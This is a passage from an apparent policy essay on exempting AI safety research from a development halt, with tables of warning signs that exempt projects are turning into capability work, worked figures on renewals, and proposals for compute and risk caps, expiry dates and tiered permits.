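Exempt work could turn into ordinary capability work gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. An overseer could watch for the signs below, most of which also have innocent explanations.

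| Sign | Innocent explanation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt work uses a growing share of computing power | A promising method needs a larger test | A fixed cap in chip-hours |
| Officials renew a project that has no results | The problem is hard | Expiry dates and intermediate targets |
| The laboratory's models get better at general tasks | A useful safety method had a side effect | Outside testing, and a ban on using the improved model in products |
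| A project uses much less than it requested | The researchers found a cheaper method | A smaller allocation next time |
| Work moves into a category with looser rules | Someone had classified it wrongly | One cap that covers all categories |
| Capability researchers join exempt teams | The teams need their skills | A staff register, and a waiting period before they return |
| Data and untested methods pile up near the end of the halt | The company wants to be ready | Gradual increases in the training limit |

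Exempt work's share of a developer's computing power can rise even when the work hasn't grown. If exempt work always uses 5,000 chips while the developer's total falls from 100,000 to 50,000, the exempt share doubles from 5% to 10%. Overseers should track both the share and the number of chips. They should also be careful with safety scores, since Ren and colleagues found that many mostly measure capability. Otherwise, a laboratory could present capability gains as safety results to justify renewing its exemption.

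Renewals deserve particular attention because mislabelled projects make up a growing share of those that have yet to produce a safety result. Suppose that 10% of approved projects are really capability work and never produce a safety result, while each sound project has a 40% chance of producing one each term.

| Terms without a result | Mislabelled share of the projects still without one |
|---|---|
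| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 34% |

After two terms, the share exceeds one in five, the point at which the 20 projects in the earlier example stopped reducing risk. Officials could therefore refuse a third term to any project without a result unless outside experts recommend renewal. Automatic refusal would be too harsh because 36% of the sound projects would also have no result by then.

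### How to set a cap

Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. In addition to capping it, officials could cap the total risk that exempt projects add, without subtracting their expected benefits. This would limit the damage if the safety research failed. For the fictional interpretability project, the central estimate of added risk is 0.025 percentage points, so a cap of 0.1 points would allow four such projects. On the pessimistic estimate of 0.060 points, the same cap would allow only one.

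When a halt begins, none of the allowance is left for projects that add risk before they reduce it. Governments could solve this by keeping some of the allowance in reserve. In the fictional ledger, the total reaches 1% at the end of year three, after rising 0.5 points that year. If the risk rises evenly, stopping at 0.9% would bring the halt forward by about ten weeks and leave 0.1 points for exempt research. Developers would object to losing the ten weeks, but they could then apply for a share of the reserve.

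The cap for alignment research need not shrink each year, as the methyl bromide cap did. Growers needed less of the gas as they adopted substitutes, whereas alignment researchers might need more computing power after finding a method worth testing. A fixed cap would be a reasonable start, to be raised only after an outside body had reviewed the results. A declining cap would suit defensive tasks that eventually run out, such as repairing a known set of software flaws.

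Expiry dates should end permission automatically, so that a slow or divided regulator doesn't extend a project by failing to decide. The Court in the whaling case thought a research programme should have a time frame with intermediate targets. For an AI project, a target could be a result that another team has reproduced or a safeguard a developer has started using. The number of papers would be a poor target, especially when AI agents can write them.

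### When the rules are too tight

Strict rules can also increase risk. In the earlier example of 20 projects, two mislabelled ones add 0.12 points and 18 sound ones remove 0.27, for a net reduction of 0.15. A stricter rule that blocked both mislabelled projects would reduce risk further only if it blocked fewer than eight of the sound ones. If it blocked 12, the remaining six would remove only 0.09 points, less than the 0.15 removed under the looser rule.

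Regulators may not notice when they wrongly reject a safety project, because nobody can point to the method the team would have discovered. A leaked capability technique, by contrast, causes a scandal. Officials who expect blame for bad approvals but not for bad refusals will refuse too many projects.

The virus pauses show how easily a broad rule can halt defensive work. Scientists needed the MERS experiments to test treatments, and half of the ten exceptions went to research on that virus. In the strawberry nursery case, the provincial government refused to allow chloropicrin as a substitute, which prolonged the use of a gas that the treaty was meant to eliminate. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by rejecting a new safeguard because it was not on the approved list, while developers went on running existing models with weaker safeguards.

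If safety researchers have to wait months for each permit, some will leave for other work, and relaxing the rules later won't bring them back immediately. A company with many lawyers can also get through a slow process more easily than a university team can, so strict rules could leave most of the exempt work with the developers that have the strongest reasons to misuse the exemption.

Officials could avoid some of this by making the procedure stricter for more dangerous research. Research that uses old models and little computing power could begin as soon as a laboratory registered it, with random inspections afterwards. Projects that use a frontier model would need approval, but officials would have to decide within a fixed time and explain any refusal. A rejected applicant could appeal to a separate panel. Governments could also set aside part of the capped computing power for university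 and non-profit teams, which have no frontier product to restart when the halt ends.
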